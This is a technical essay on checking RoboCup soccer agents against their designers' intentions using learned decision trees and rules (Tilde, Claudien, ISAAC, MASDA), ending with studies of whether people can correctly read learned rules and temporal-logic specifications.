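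The checkers also chose the vocabulary for the questions, using terms that made sense to them as observers of a soccer game. These included each player's area of the field and conditions such as `haveball`, `ball_near_othergoal` and `ball_in_penaltyarea`. Some of these concepts did not occur in the players' program, so a question in the tree need not correspond to any test in the code.

### The first tree

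From these data Tilde learned the following tree, with the correct and total snapshots for each leaf in brackets:

```
seeball ?
+--yes: ball_in_my_area ?
|       +--yes: haveball ?
|       |       +--yes: ball_near_othergoal ?
|       |       |       +--yes: shoottogoal   [15 / 15]
|       |       |       +--no:  passtobuddy   [122 / 124]
|       |       +--no:  movetoball            [1007 / 1015]
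|       +--no:  bucket_was_empty ?
|               +--yes: moveback              [342 / 347]
|               +--no:  watch_ball            [2541 / 3460]
+--no:  search_ball                           [7770 / 7771]
```

A player that does not see the ball turns to look for it. If the ball is in the player's area, the player runs to it. Once it has the ball, it shoots if it is near the opponents' goal and otherwise passes. If the ball is outside its area, the player goes home when the bucket has run out and otherwise watches the ball. Anyone who knows soccer can follow this description and question it, for example by asking whether a player should ignore a loose ball just outside its area.

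There is no leaf for `moveto`. This does not prove that players never made such a move, because a leaf names only its most common action. But any such move would count as an error in one of the six leaves, and the next part of the experiment showed that most of the errors were moves home. A player could therefore have run somewhere else in at most about 50 of the 12,732 snapshots. On this point the players kept very closely to their design, at least with a margin of 5 units.

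Overall, the tree gives the right action for 11,797 snapshots, or 92.7%. The `search_ball` leaf inflates this figure because it contains 61% of the snapshots and is almost always right. Predicting "search" every time would be right in about 61% of cases. When the player saw the ball, and therefore had a real choice to make, the tree is right in 81.2% of snapshots.

The `watch_ball` leaf contains 919 of the tree's 935 errors, and the other five leaves contain the remaining 16. The `watch_ball` leaf is right for 2,541 of its 3,460 snapshots, or 73.4%. A designer could see from this tree that the situation to investigate is when the player sees the ball, the ball is outside the player's area, and the bucket has not run out.

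### Inside the worst leaf

The leaf does not show what the players did in the other 919 cases. To find out, the group ran Claudien on the snapshots of that situation. It returned two rules that both apply when a player takes some action, sees the ball outside its own area, and has a bucket that has not run out. One rule gives the action as `watch_ball`, which is right in 73% of cases, and the other gives it as `moveback`, which is right in 26%.

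The first rule repeats the leaf of the tree. The second accounts for almost all of the leaf's errors, since 26% of 3,460 is about 900. In those snapshots, players were going home even though the designers thought they shouldn't. At one snapshot every 0.4 seconds, this comes to about half a minute per player in a ten-minute game.

Such a mixture can mean that the program is inconsistent, or that it follows a regular rule based on something missing from the log or the vocabulary. So the designers could see from the 26% where the players' behaviour differed from their own description of it, but they still had to find the reason.

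Driessens and colleagues traced the unexpected behaviour to the bucket, a counter that sometimes ran out while a player was busy with the game. The player then failed to respond straight away and went home later, when the designers no longer expected it to. The snapshot of player 5 running to the ball, from the earlier log, contains the fact `bucket(1)`. If each cycle lowered the counter by one, it was about to reach zero while the player was still chasing the ball. If the player dealt with the ball first and the ball then left its area, the counter might already have restarted from its full value by the time the player turned for home. A snapshot taken then would show a player with a full bucket going home instead of watching the ball. This reconstruction fits their explanation but may be wrong about the timing, because Driessens and colleagues do not describe the sequence in this detail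 or print the definition of `bucket_was_empty`.

It helped that the designers had logged the counter and included a question about it in the vocabulary. Without that question, the 347 snapshots in the `moveback` leaf would have joined the 3,460 in the `watch_ball` leaf, and the combined leaf would have been right in about 67% of cases. The designers would still have seen a mixture of watching and going home, but the tree would not have separated the moves home they expected from those they did not, or connected either kind with the counter.

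It is also unclear how much of this the group could have found by simpler means. Watching a replay might have shown players running home at odd moments, and reading the counter's code carefully might have revealed the delay. The group did not compare the method with either, and they do not say whether the fault surprised them. The tree did show how common the problem was and precisely when it arose.

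### The repair and the second tree

The group removed the bucket instead of making players respond to it at once. Under the new rule, a player went home when it noticed that it was too far from its home position. This changed the design as well as the program, because the designers had originally intended players to return at regular intervals. The tree had first revealed a failure of verification, since the players did not do what the design required. The designers' response, choosing a different requirement, was a matter of validation.

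They then logged the new players and ran Tilde again:

```
seeball ?
+--yes: ball_in_my_area ?
|       +--yes: haveball ?
|       |       +--yes: ball_near_othergoal ?
|       |       |       +--yes: shoottogoal   [48 / 48]
|       |       |       +--no:  passtobuddy   [85 / 85]
|       |       +--no:  movetoball            [796 / 810]
|       +--no:  at_place ?
|               +--yes: watch_ball            [3826 / 3840]
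|               +--no:  moveback              [384 / 394]
+--no:  search_ball                           [7180 / 7318]
```

The tree has the same shape as the first one, but a question about the player's position replaces the one about the bucket. The accuracy of the `watch_ball` leaf rose from 73.4% to 99.6%. Among all snapshots in which the player saw the ball, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 99.3%.

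This is good evidence that the repair removed the inconsistency. But the improvement is so large because the new program sends a player home when it is too far away, and the vocabulary contains a question, `at_place`, that tests nearly the same condition. A program that follows a rule the vocabulary can express will produce an accurate leaf even if the rule is bad. If the designers had programmed players to go home whenever the ball was in the left half of the field, and had defined a question about that, the leaf would probably have been just as accurate.

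It is also unclear whether `at_place` was available in the first run. If it was, it did not help Tilde separate the players who went home from those who watched, which would support the view that the bucket was sending players home regardless of where they were. If the group added it only afterwards, the first tree doesn't show whether location mattered.

The second tree also contains something new that Driessens and colleagues do not discuss. The table shows the number of errors in each leaf.

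| Leaf | Errors in the first tree | Errors in the second tree |
|---|---|---|
| `shoottogoal` | 0 | 0 |
| `passtobuddy` | 2 | 0 |
| `movetoball` | 8 | 14 |
| `moveback` | 5 | 10 |
| `watch_ball` | 919 | 14 |
| `search_ball` | 1 | 138 |
| Total | 935 | 176 |

When a player did not see the ball, it did something other than search for it in 1 of 7,771 snapshots in the first log and 138 of 7,318 in the second. The leaf for this case is still 98.1% accurate, but it now contains more than three quarters of the tree's errors.

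The repair may have caused this. In the first log, the bucket almost never sent a player home while the ball was out of sight. If the new rule took priority over searching, a player who was too far from home would run back without first looking for the ball. Designers might or might not approve of that, depending on how much they care about keeping players in position. Other explanations are possible, for instance that players had begun to run to where they last saw the ball. Tilde did not add `at_place` below this leaf, but that does not rule out the first explanation. If players who were too far from home still searched for the ball in most cases, both new leaves would name `search_ball`, and pruning would merge them again.

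The group could have settled the question by running Claudien on these snapshots, as they had on the `watch_ball` leaf. The example suggests that designers should compare the two trees leaf by leaf after a repair. Anyone who looked only at the total, which fell from 935 errors to 176, might miss that a previously regular part of the program had changed.

### Did the team play better?

Driessens and colleagues write that the more consistent behaviour improved the players' performance in RoboCup. They say that players who went home only when necessary could spend more time following the ball and the other players, and so reacted faster. They don't report scores, the number of games or the opponents, so readers can't check the claim about performance.

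The leaf counts give some support to the first half of the argument. The number of snapshots that the tree correctly classifies as a player watching the ball rose from 2,541 to 3,826, even though the second log has slightly fewer classified snapshots. Moves home fell from about 1,240 to between 384 and 550, depending on how many of the second tree's errors were moves home. So players spent more of their time watching the ball and less moving home.

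However, the share of snapshots in which the player saw the ball rose only from 39% to 41%. Snapshots of shots rose from 15 to 48, while those of passes fell from 122 to 85 and those of moves to the ball from 1,007 to 796. A single game can produce differences like these by chance, for example if the ball spends more time near the opponents' goal, so the extra shots do not establish that the attack was stronger. To show that the repair helped, the group would have needed to play both versions against the same opponents many times. The simulator made this possible, and the group later used the results of simulated games to tune the RoboCup-98 players.

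### How far the result depended on first-order trees

The method's distinguishing feature is that its trees can contain variables, but neither soccer tree contains any, and neither do Claudien's two rules. Blockeel and colleagues also used only questions without variables on the soccer data, following *Using ILP-systems for verification and validation of multi-agent systems*. They call a language without variables propositional.

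The variables are in the background knowledge instead, as an invented definition of one of the questions shows:

```
ball_in_my_area :- mynumber(N), area(N, Left, Right, Bottom, Top),
                   ball(X, Y, Time),
                   X >= Left, X =< Right, Y >= Bottom, Y =< Top.
```

The rule looks up the player's number, uses it to find the limits of the player's area, and checks whether the ball is inside them. It has eight variables, but the tree shows only `ball_in_my_area`, so a single tree can describe eleven players with eleven different areas. However, a person wrote the definition, and Tilde only selected it because it predicted the player's action better than the alternatives.

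An ordinary table learner could have done the same. A short program could compute each condition for every snapshot and write the results to a table, with one column per condition and one for the action. Given this table, C4.5 should find essentially the same tree. Van Laer and De Raedt say one advantage of the Leuven approach is that an upgraded learner gives identical results to the original on identical propositional data. Table learners were already in use in simulated soccer. Stone and Veloso (1997), in *Using Decision Tree Confidence Factors for Multiagent Control*, made a tree trained with C4.5 part of the players' behaviour, but they did so to control the players, not to check them.

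The first tree uses only five questions, so its snapshots fall into at most 32 combinations of answers. If the designers had known which five questions mattered, they could have found the problem without a learning program by counting the actions for each combination. The learner was useful because it selected those five from a longer list and put them in an order that made the result easy to read. With 20 candidate questions, there would be over a million possible combinations, too many for anyone to check by eye.

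Working in Prolog did have practical advantages. The group kept the raw facts separate from the definitions, so a checker who wanted to try a margin of 3 units instead of 5, or to add a question about the penalty area, only had to edit a definition and run Tilde again. With a table, the checker would also have to recompute the columns. This is convenient when the designers repeat the process several times, but a modern script could be just as convenient.

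The experiment therefore shows that a readable tree, learned from a log with a well-chosen vocabulary, can lead designers to a fault in their own program. It provides no evidence that the variables in logical trees make such faults easier to find, because the preliminary players' choices could be described without them, using a few simple conditions such as where the ball was and whether the player had it.

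The RoboCup-98 players would have been a better test. Their choice of action depended partly on a value called `GoalFree`, which was higher when fewer obstacles stood between the player and the opponents' goal. A tree describing such a player might have to check whether some opponent X is between the player and the goal, and then whether X is close enough to reach the ball. Driessens and colleagues report no tree for that version of the team.

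## Can the method check a team as well as a single player?

The method can check some properties of a team, but not with the trees described so far. Each of those relates one player's beliefs to that player's own action, and a team can fail even when every player acts correctly given its own beliefs.

Suppose the designers want a player to leave a loose ball to any teammate who is nearer to it. The ball is 3 units from player 4 and 4 units from player 5. Player 5 judges this correctly and leaves the ball to player 4. Player 4 misjudges player 5's position by 1.5 units, thinks player 5 is 2.5 units from the ball, and leaves the ball to player 5. Both players follow the rule and both snapshots end up in the correct leaf, but nobody goes for the ball.

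A team can also fail when every belief is correct. The KULRoT players ran to the ball only when it was in their own area. If the eleven areas left a gap, all eleven players would watch a ball that stopped there and none would run to it. If two areas overlapped, two teammates would chase a ball in the overlap. Driessens and colleagues do not give the areas' boundaries, so it is unclear whether either happened. A tree learned from single snapshots could not reveal such a gap, because each player, taken separately, is right to watch a ball outside its own area.

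### Comparing the players' beliefs

To find such faults, a checker needs records that cover several players at once. Driessens and colleagues made records of this kind for one experiment. They merged the logs so that each snapshot contained the beliefs of several players at the same moment. They then ran Claudien to learn how often the players disagreed about positions, and by how much. It found several rules, of which they print one. Here it is with the variables renamed and the conditions reordered:

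```
Gap < 2 if mynumber(A, NrA), vplayer(A, my, NrA, X1, Y1),
           mynumber(B, NrB), vplayer(B, my, NrA, X2, Y2),
           vplayer(B, my, NrB, X3, Y3), not(A = B),
           distance(X1, Y1, X2, Y2, Gap),
           distance(X2, Y2, X3, Y3, Apart), Apart < 10.
```

A and B are two different players on the same team. Each fact now starts with the player whose belief it records, so the rule compares three points:

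- (X1, Y1) is where A believes itself to be;
- (X2, Y2) is where B believes A to be;
- (X3, Y3) is where B believes itself to be.

`Gap` is the distance between where A places itself and where B places A, and `Apart` is the distance between the two players as B sees it. In words, the rule is that if B believes A is less than 10 units away, the two disagree about A's position by less than 2 units. For example, if A places itself at (10, 5), while B places A at (11, 6) and itself at (15, 9), then `Gap` is about 1.4 and `Apart` is 5, so the rule holds.

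The rule has an accuracy of 78%. In the other 22% of cases the disagreement was 2 units or more, and the rule does not show how much more. It is also unclear whether the figure is local or global accuracy. Eleven players form 110 ordered pairs, so a global accuracy of 78% would mean that all the nearby pairs agreed at 78% of the moments, which is a much stronger result than agreement in 78% of the individual pairs.

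The group also found that the players estimated a teammate's position best from a distance of 10 units, and that the disagreement grew beyond this distance. They considered all the rules acceptable and concluded that the players' beliefs did not differ much, but they do not say how much disagreement they would have called a fault. An error of 2 units hardly matters when a player needs to know only roughly where its teammates are, but it matters a great deal when two players are deciding who is nearer the ball. In the example above, players 4 and 5 leave the ball to each other even though they satisfy the printed rule.

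Some of the disagreement may come from movement, because B believed A was still where B had last seen it. The "v" in `vplayer` presumably stands for "valid" and means that the rule compares only recent sightings. If so, the rule leaves out players who had lost sight of each other, who are the most likely to disagree.

Players can agree with each other and still be wrong. For example, if their shared program miscalculated positions and placed everything 5 units too far to the left, they would all hold the same false beliefs. Disagreement is more informative, because when two beliefs about A's position differ, at least one must be wrong.

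Driessens and colleagues compared beliefs only with other beliefs because, according to a footnote, it is impossible to know a player's real position. This is true for the players during a game, but the soccer server has to track the real positions to simulate the game, and other researchers analysed teams using recorded games from the 1997 and 1998 tournaments. A checker with such a recording could have compared each belief with the truth.

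This rule is also the only result from the group's soccer experiments that gains much from using variables. They let one rule cover every pair of players, whereas a table with one row per moment would need separate columns for all 110 pairs. But a checker could instead make a table with one row per pair and only two columns, `Gap` and `Apart`, and plot one against the other. The graph would show everything Claudien could learn about these two quantities, as well as the size of the largest disagreements.

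Merged snapshots can also be used to check actions, although the group reports no such test. A checker could define `somebody_goes` as true when at least one player has the ball or is moving to it. Claudien could then test whether `somebody_goes` is true whenever somebody sees the ball. A counterexample would be a moment when at least one player saw the ball but nobody had it or was moving to it.

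### Adding the order of events

A merged snapshot still describes only one moment, while even a simple pass consists of a kick by one player and a later touch by another. The user can add some history to a snapshot for the tree to test, such as which player last touched the ball. But the user has to decide in advance which past events to keep and how far back to go.

Researchers at the University of Southern California ran into this difficulty with ISAAC, a program that analyses RoboCup teams from records of their games and needs no access to the players' code or beliefs. *Automated Assistants to Aid Humans in Understanding Team Behaviors* (Raines, Tambe and Marsella, 2000) describes the original version, which searched the records for sequences of kicks that a person had defined beforehand. Nair, Tambe and colleagues later wanted ISAAC to learn the sequences itself (*Automated Assistants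 for Analyzing Team Behaviors*, 2004). They tried decision trees but gave them up, because it was hard to represent order flexibly and because trees are built from features that separate classes, whereas they wanted to know which sequences occurred and how often.

They chose a finite automaton instead, a network of states joined by links. ISAAC takes the last few kicks before each goal and labels each by who made it: the eventual scorer ("shooter"), another player on the same team ("teammate") or an opponent. It adds these sequences to the automaton, working backwards from the goal, so sequences with the same ending share states. Each link carries a count of how often the team used it. The user chooses the number of kicks. For the best eight teams at RoboCup-98, two kicks allowed at most three patterns, too few to distinguish the teams. Five kicks produced an average of 16.75 patterns per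 team, and 29 for one team, which is a lot to read. Nair and colleagues settled on three kicks, which produced an average of 6.63 patterns.

The patterns differed clearly between teams. Windmill Wanderer, which came third that year, scored 17 of its 37 goals after the shooter had made all three kicks, and another 9 after a teammate had controlled the ball and passed. By contrast, Raines and colleagues found that the team ISIS scored 20 of its 35 goals when the last kick before the shooter's came from an opponent, so it depended heavily on opponents' mistakes.

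ISAAC also searches for near misses, sequences that resemble a scoring pattern until the last step but do not end in a goal. For Windmill Wanderer it found 27 near misses for the dribbling pattern and 4 for the passing pattern. Dribbling therefore led to a goal in 17 of 44 cases (39%) and passing in 9 of 13 (69%). The designers might respond by making the team pass more, but there were only 13 passing cases, and the players may have passed mainly when it gave them an easy shot.

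The counts are the most useful part for a comparison with designers' intentions. Nair and colleagues point out that developers can discover that a pattern they deliberately built hardly ever occurs, or that one they never planned is common. Developers can also use the counts to compare versions of a team. Humboldt University entered both its 1997 and 1998 teams at RoboCup-98. The 1997 team scored only one goal from a move in which it kept control of the ball throughout, while the 1998 team scored 51 of its 88 goals this way. A chi-square test, which measures how far two sets of frequencies differ, gave 81.34, and any value above 15.51 counts as a significant difference. The 1998 team finished second and the 1997 team below sixteenth, but Nair and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that the change in scoring patterns caused the improvement.

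Bombini, Ros and colleagues (2010), in *Analysing the behaviour of robot teams through relational sequential pattern mining*, stayed closer to the Leuven approach. They also described behaviour with logical facts, but added the relation `next_a(T1, T2)`, which means that the action at time T2 directly follows the one at T1. Here is one of the patterns they found, with the variables renamed:

```
getball(T1, X), next_a(T1, T2), pass(T2, X, Y), next_a(T2, T3),
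progressToGoal(T3, Y), next_a(T3, T4), pass(T4, Y, X)
```

T1 to T4 are times, and X and Y are robots. Robot X gets the ball and passes to Y, which moves towards the goal and passes back to X. Without the variables, the pattern would include two passes but not the fact that the ball returns to the robot that started the move.

To find such patterns, the learner starts with single events and extends them step by step. It drops any pattern that occurs in fewer than 10% of the sequences, since extending a pattern cannot make it more common.

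Bombini and colleagues tested this on two teams from RoboCup's league for four-legged robots, in simulated games of two attackers against two opponents. They knew in advance how the teams differed. One used case-based reasoning. It found the best match for the current situation among 136 stored situations and carried out the plan stored with it, which often included a pass. In the other team, which was reactive, each robot went after the ball and then headed for the goal alone, so passes happened only by chance. The simulator gave every robot exact positions, so the disagreements that the Leuven group had studied could not arise. The researchers ran 4,000 trials against a defender and a goalkeeper and 1,600 against two defenders. From the recorded positions of the robots and the ball, they derived 14,590 sequences of actions.

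They ranked the patterns by how well each one distinguishes the teams, using the Fisher score:

```
F = Σ nᵢ (μᵢ − μ)²  /  Σ nᵢ σᵢ²
```

For team i, nᵢ is the number of sequences, μᵢ is the average number of times the pattern occurs in a sequence, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of that number. μ is the average over both teams. The score is high when the teams' averages are far apart relative to the variation within each team.

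The highest score among the listed examples was 0.235, for a pattern typical of the case-based team, in which a robot gets the ball and then passes it. The reactive team's highest-scoring pattern, at 0.071, was a robot moving towards the goal and losing the ball to an opponent. Both patterns fit the teams' known strategies. But even a score of 0.235 means that the variation between the teams was less than a quarter of the variation within them, so this pattern alone could not reliably show which team had produced a given sequence.

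### Passes and promises

Bombini and colleagues treat passing as a sign of collaboration and write that a pass in a pattern is enough to identify the case-based team, but their counts do not fully support this. The table shows passes as a share of all recognised actions in the trials against a defender and a goalkeeper, for each of the four starting positions.

| Starting position | Case-based team | Reactive team |
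|---|---|---|
| A | 2,285 of 7,991 (29%) | 1,325 of 4,268 (31%) |
| B | 3,135 of 8,451 (37%) | 557 of 4,464 (12%) |
| C | 2,293 of 7,613 (30%) | 47 of 2,622 (2%) |
| D | 2,023 of 6,648 (30%) | 190 of 3,185 (6%) |

From position A, passes made up a slightly larger share of the reactive team's actions, although nobody had programmed it to pass. This is because an action counts as a pass whenever one robot kicks the ball and a teammate gets it, whether or not the kicker was trying to pass. Several of the patterns the paper lists as typical of the reactive team also contain passes.

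A record of positions therefore cannot show whether a team cooperates by design. The log also has to include information about the robots' plans, such as the messages the case-based robots exchanged. The robot nearest the ball chose a stored plan and told the others, who reported when they were in position. A checker who logged these messages could tell planned passes from accidental ones.

Nair and colleagues used messages in this way when they applied ISAAC to a different kind of team. Eleven programs, including a route planner and eight simulated helicopter pilots, had to evacuate civilians from hostile territory. Their actions were too varied to compare directly, but they used a shared language to announce when they committed to a plan or completed it. ISAAC learned which sequences of messages led to a completed evacuation. A change of tactics might show up, for example, as fewer exchanges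 about missile threats.

An announced commitment is a kind of promise, and promises concern what happens later. Suppose player 5 announces that it will take the ball. The designers may require player 4 to stay away until player 5 has kicked it. A tree of single snapshots can contain the rule that player 4 stays away when it has just heard the announcement, but not the requirement that it continues to do so until the kick. Temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic, can express this:

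```
always( announces(5) → ( not goes(4) until kicks(5) ) )
```

The arrow means "if ... then". As usually defined, "until" also requires the kick to happen eventually, so player 5 breaks the rule if it never kicks the ball. This can't be proved from a log, because the kick might have come after the log ended. In practice the checker needs a deadline, such as a kick within 50 steps.

Newer ILP systems also accept richer rules than Tilde, including rules with exceptions. *Towards Explainable Agency in Multi-Agent Systems Using Inductive Logic Programming* (Patil and Främling, 2021) proposes using one of these systems to explain the behaviour of several interacting agents, but reports no measurements for its prototype.

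### Recovering a joint plan

A joint plan gives different players different parts, often in different places. *Discovering Strategic Behaviour of Multi-Agent Systems in Adversary Settings* (Mirchevska, Luštrek and colleagues, 2012) presents MASDA, an algorithm that tries to recover such plans from game records. The researchers applied it to ten games played by Helios, the 2010 champion of RoboCup's two-dimensional simulation league. They chose high-scoring games, in which Helios averaged 7.4 goals, because MASDA can only find plays that a team repeats.

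The record of one game contains about 6,000 moments, with 512 values for each. Hand-written rules translate these into actions such as passes and dribbles, and MASDA notes where each action began and the role of the player, such as left forward. It then represents the game as a graph in which every action is a link to the next. At this stage the graph is a tangle, because no two attacks are exactly alike. MASDA simplifies it by merging similar actions, and measures how different two actions are with a weighted sum:

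```
distance = w₁ × distance on the field
         + w₂ × difference between the roles
         + w₃ × difference between the types of action
```

The last two terms use hierarchies that the user supplies. For instance, a long dribble and a short one both count as offensive movement, so they are closer to each other than either is to a pass. The user also sets the abstraction level, the distance below which MASDA merges two actions. Every attack remains a separate path if this level is too low, and different plays become one if it is too high. The paths that contain the most repeated sequences count as the team's strategy.

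In one of the plays MASDA found, the left forward passes from near the corner to the centre forward in the penalty area, who dribbles briefly and scores. MASDA uses a rule learner to describe the situation in which each step occurs. According to the printed rule for the dribble, the centre forward has the ball, the left forward is near him, the opposing goalkeeper is close, one defender is at medium distance, and a midfielder is too far back to help. A designer could compare a description like this with a planned attack.

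Two soccer experts rated 34% of the conditions in these rules very important, 34% meaningful and 32% irrelevant, so a designer would have to ignore about a third of them. The experts also judged relevance to soccer, not what Helios's programmers intended. A sequence might recur because somebody planned it, or because players who decide separately tend to end up in the same places.

Mirchevska and colleagues also tested whether the play described above recurs in games that MASDA had not learned from. They left out one game at a time, trained a model on the other nine, and measured how well it recognised the play's actions in the one left out. At the best abstraction level, the F-measure was 94%. This measure is high only if the model finds most of the right actions and raises few false alarms.

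The 94% result is limited to a single play, and the researchers decided which actions counted as part of it by using the path they had found in all ten games, including the one left out for testing. The test also considered each action separately and passed any that resembled a step of the play, so the same steps in the wrong order could have scored just as well. The result therefore shows that MASDA can recognise the parts of the play, but it does not test whether the players carried them out as a sequence.

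### From behaviour to results

A team may carry out its plan exactly and still lose, so ISAAC's other two analyses relate behaviour to results. One of them uses C5.0, a successor to C4.5, to build a tree that predicts whether an individual shot scores. The tree is built from eight features, such as the speed of the ball and the distance to the goal. The KULRoT trees, by contrast, predict what a player does.

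Raines and colleagues give an example from Andhill, the runner-up at RoboCup-97. C5.0 found a rule describing a kind of shot that had failed every time. ISAAC then reversed the rule's conditions one at a time and counted the outcomes of the team's other shots.

| Speed of the ball | Aim, measured from the centre of the goal | Goals | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2.37 metres per step | More than 6.7 metres | 0 | 66 |
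| Above 2.37 metres per step | More than 6.7 metres | 2 | 7 |
| Below 2.37 metres per step | At most 6.7 metres | 51 | 96 |

These figures suggest that Andhill should aim closer to the centre. Its developer, Tomohito Andou, said he was surprised that its shooting was so poor and that the result would help him improve the team. This is better evidence than the KULRoT experiment that learned rules can tell designers something new. But the advice may not always work. A player may have aimed at the edge of the goal because the goalkeeper was covering the centre, in which case a central shot would also have failed.

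ISAAC's analysis of whole games has far less data, because each game provides only one example. Raines and colleagues therefore combined the games of many teams and used C5.0 to learn rules for seven kinds of result, from a big win to a big loss. The rules predicted the exact kind of result in 70% of the games used for learning. On new games from RoboCup-99, this fell to 39%, or 72% when close results are also counted as correct.

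ISAAC turns the rule that best fits a game into a short written report, and three quarters of the twenty RoboCup-99 participants who answered a survey rated these reports very good. One of the rules behind them includes a condition for a big win that the 2000 paper gives as the opponents' defenders being on average at most 15 metres away, while the 2004 paper by Nair and colleagues gives it as more than 15 metres. One version must be a misprint, yet both papers print the rule beside the same match report, in which the losing side pulled its defenders back without success. A reader who knows soccer could find a sensible explanation for either version.

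## How are learned rules compared with what the designers intended, and do people do it well?

The two printed versions of ISAAC's rule contradict each other, yet a reader can make sense of both. This is a problem for the Leuven method, which relies on designers to notice when a learned rule differs from what they wanted. Designers can read the tree, run their own rules on the log, or give a repair program examples of the behaviour they want. Experiments suggest that people can apply a short, well-named rule correctly, but often fail to notice when a set of rules permits something it should not.

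### One rule compared in three ways

Suppose the designers have this intention for a player who sees the ball outside its own area: move back only when far from home, meaning more than 15 units away, and otherwise watch the ball. By mistake, the programmer typed 10 instead of 15. An invented log contains 400 snapshots of this situation, from which Tilde learns the following tree:

```
far_from_home ?
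+--yes: moveback    [90 / 90]
+--no:  watch_ball  [270 / 310]
```

The designers compare the tree with their intention one branch at a time. They follow each path, describe the situation, and ask what the player should do in it. Here both leaves name the right action, so someone who reads only the actions will approve the program. The only sign of the fault is in the figures in brackets, which show that in 40 snapshots a player near home did something other than watch.

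If the designers also let Tilde ask about the distance itself, it finds the programmer's threshold:

```
home_distance(D), D > 10 ?
+--yes: moveback    [130 / 130]
+--no:  watch_ball  [270 / 270]
```

This tree makes no errors and clearly contradicts the design, whereas the less accurate tree seemed to match it. The designers now only have to compare 10 with 15.

Another way is to write the intention as a rule and list the snapshots that break it. A player breaks the rule if it moves back from 15 units or less, so the designers run this query on every snapshot:

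```
action(moveback), home_distance(D), D =< 15
```

The query succeeds for 40 snapshots, all with distances between 10 and 15, which makes the fault almost obvious. This check does not use Tilde. However, the query would not detect a fault in a team that never went home, because it checks that players go home only when they are far away, not that they always do so when far away. Designers who want both need a second query for players who are more than 15 units from home and do not move back.

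To list disagreements, the designers must write down what they want, which the learned rules were supposed to spare them. But they can do this one rule at a time, after reading the tree for ideas about what to ask. The tree also covers behaviour for which nobody has written a rule. If the list is long, the designers can use Tilde to help summarise it by labelling each snapshot "agrees" or "disagrees" and learning a tree that predicts the label.

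The last way is to supply examples of desired behaviour to a revision system such as Krust. Craw and Sleeman (1991), in *The Flexibility of Speculative Refinement*, explain that Krust generates many possible changes to a knowledge base to correct a single wrongly solved task, then keeps the version that performs best in tests. Suppose the player's program consists of two rules, of which it uses the first that applies:

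```
do(moveback)   :- home_distance(D), D > 10.
do(watch_ball).
```

The designers supply one example in which a player 12 units from home should watch the ball. The program moves the player back instead, so a system that works like Krust looks for the rules that could have caused the error and proposes repairs. It could delete the first rule, swap the two rules, or raise the threshold to 12. All three repairs give the right answer for this example, so the system then tests them on others. If one of these has a player 20 units from home who should move back, only raising the threshold gives the right answer.

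But a threshold of 12 is still wrong, and the system cannot detect the error without an example between 12 and 15 units. Similarly, in later tests of the Krust approach on two aerospace applications with planted faults, the tool repaired the faults except where the examples contained too little evidence of them. The designers should therefore choose examples close to the boundary they care about, and learn a new tree after the repair.

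Driessens and colleagues also mention De Raedt's own revision system, Clint, but don't report trying Clint or Krust on the soccer players. Krust repairs rules, but the group wrote its RoboCup-98 players in Java, so somebody would have had to rewrite the players' decisions as rules first, or use the proposed repair as a hint for changing the Java code by hand.

### Four causes of a mismatch

A mismatch between the tree and the intention is a reason to change the program only if the program is wrong. Instead, the intention may be wrong or incomplete, the vocabulary may lack a needed word, or the tree Tilde learned may describe the log badly.

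A learning error is the easiest to rule out, because the designers can run their queries directly on the log. Suppose another log has 302 snapshots of a player watching the ball and 8 of a player moving back, all from more than 15 units away. If the user has set Tilde to require at least ten snapshots in every leaf, it cannot separate those eight. The tree is then a single leaf, `watch_ball [302 / 310]`, which seems to show that players never move back on purpose. The queries find no violations in the log, so this evidence gives no reason to repair the program. The designers should lower the minimum or record a longer game, then learn the tree again.

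If the queries return violations, the designers should look at some of those snapshots before they change the program. It helps to hide the logged action and ask what the player ought to do. Suppose that in all 40 snapshots from the first example, an opponent was running with the ball towards the player's empty area. The designers may well answer that the player should go home, even from 12 units away. In that case their rule was incomplete, and they should add the exception to it and leave the program alone. If they took Krust's examples from the unrevised rule, Krust would remove behaviour they want.

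People who write formal rules often find that the rules don't mean what they intended. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes this problem for signal temporal logic (STL), a language for stating how measured quantities should behave over time. For example, `G[0,50] (home_distance < 15)` means that the distance stays below 15 at every moment from 0 to 50. The researchers used a tool called STL Debugger, in which a user writes a formula, inspects what it means, often discovers that it differs from the intention, and revises it. They found the tool useful both for beginners and for people with a background in logic, including themselves.

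A word missing from the vocabulary produces a different pattern. Suppose the designers agree that the players in the 40 snapshots should have watched the ball, but the distances are scattered between 0 and 15, and no permitted question separates these snapshots from the other 270. The players may be going home when they are tired, while the vocabulary has no question about stamina. If the log records stamina, the designers only need to add a definition and run Tilde again. Otherwise, they have to change what the players log and play another game. Neither step will help if the program chooses between the two actions at random.

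A badly defined word, like a missing one, can make the tree show exceptions to a rule. For example, the checker may measure `far_from_home` from the centre of the player's area, while the program measures it from the spot where the player lines up at kick-off. The tree would then show exceptions even though the program follows a sensible version of the rule, and the designers would have to decide which measurement they meant.

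The remaining case is a program error, where the designers can describe the exceptions but still reject them. In the original example, players went home from between 10 and 15 units away, which nobody wanted, and the number 10 is in the code. The designers correct the error, log a new game and learn a new tree.

The causes can also occur together. Of the 40 exceptions, 30 might come from the wrong threshold and 10 from a sensible reaction to an attack. Even after finding a missing word, the designers still have to decide whether tired players should go home. With the KULRoT players' bucket counter, the designers found an error in the program and also changed their minds about the requirement.

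### Do people notice a bad rule?

This comparison assumes that designers understand the learned rules. Driessens and colleagues write that designers or users can readily interpret induced rules, but they don't report testing this with readers. In their review of twenty years of ILP, Muggleton and colleagues likewise say that logic programs are usually easy to translate into sentences that an expert in the field can understand.

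Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, examined a similar claim, that specifications in temporal logic are interpretable. They found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim or a similar one. Three cited research on people to support it, and none had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

One experiment had 62 participants, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification of the blue team's plans. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into the red players, who never moved. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win, whether it allowed plans that lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

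The participants answered 30 such questions each and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, getting most of the valid ones right and most of those that allowed a loss wrong.

Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but the 13 in the familiar group were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues presented each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the formats, although many participants preferred the English text.

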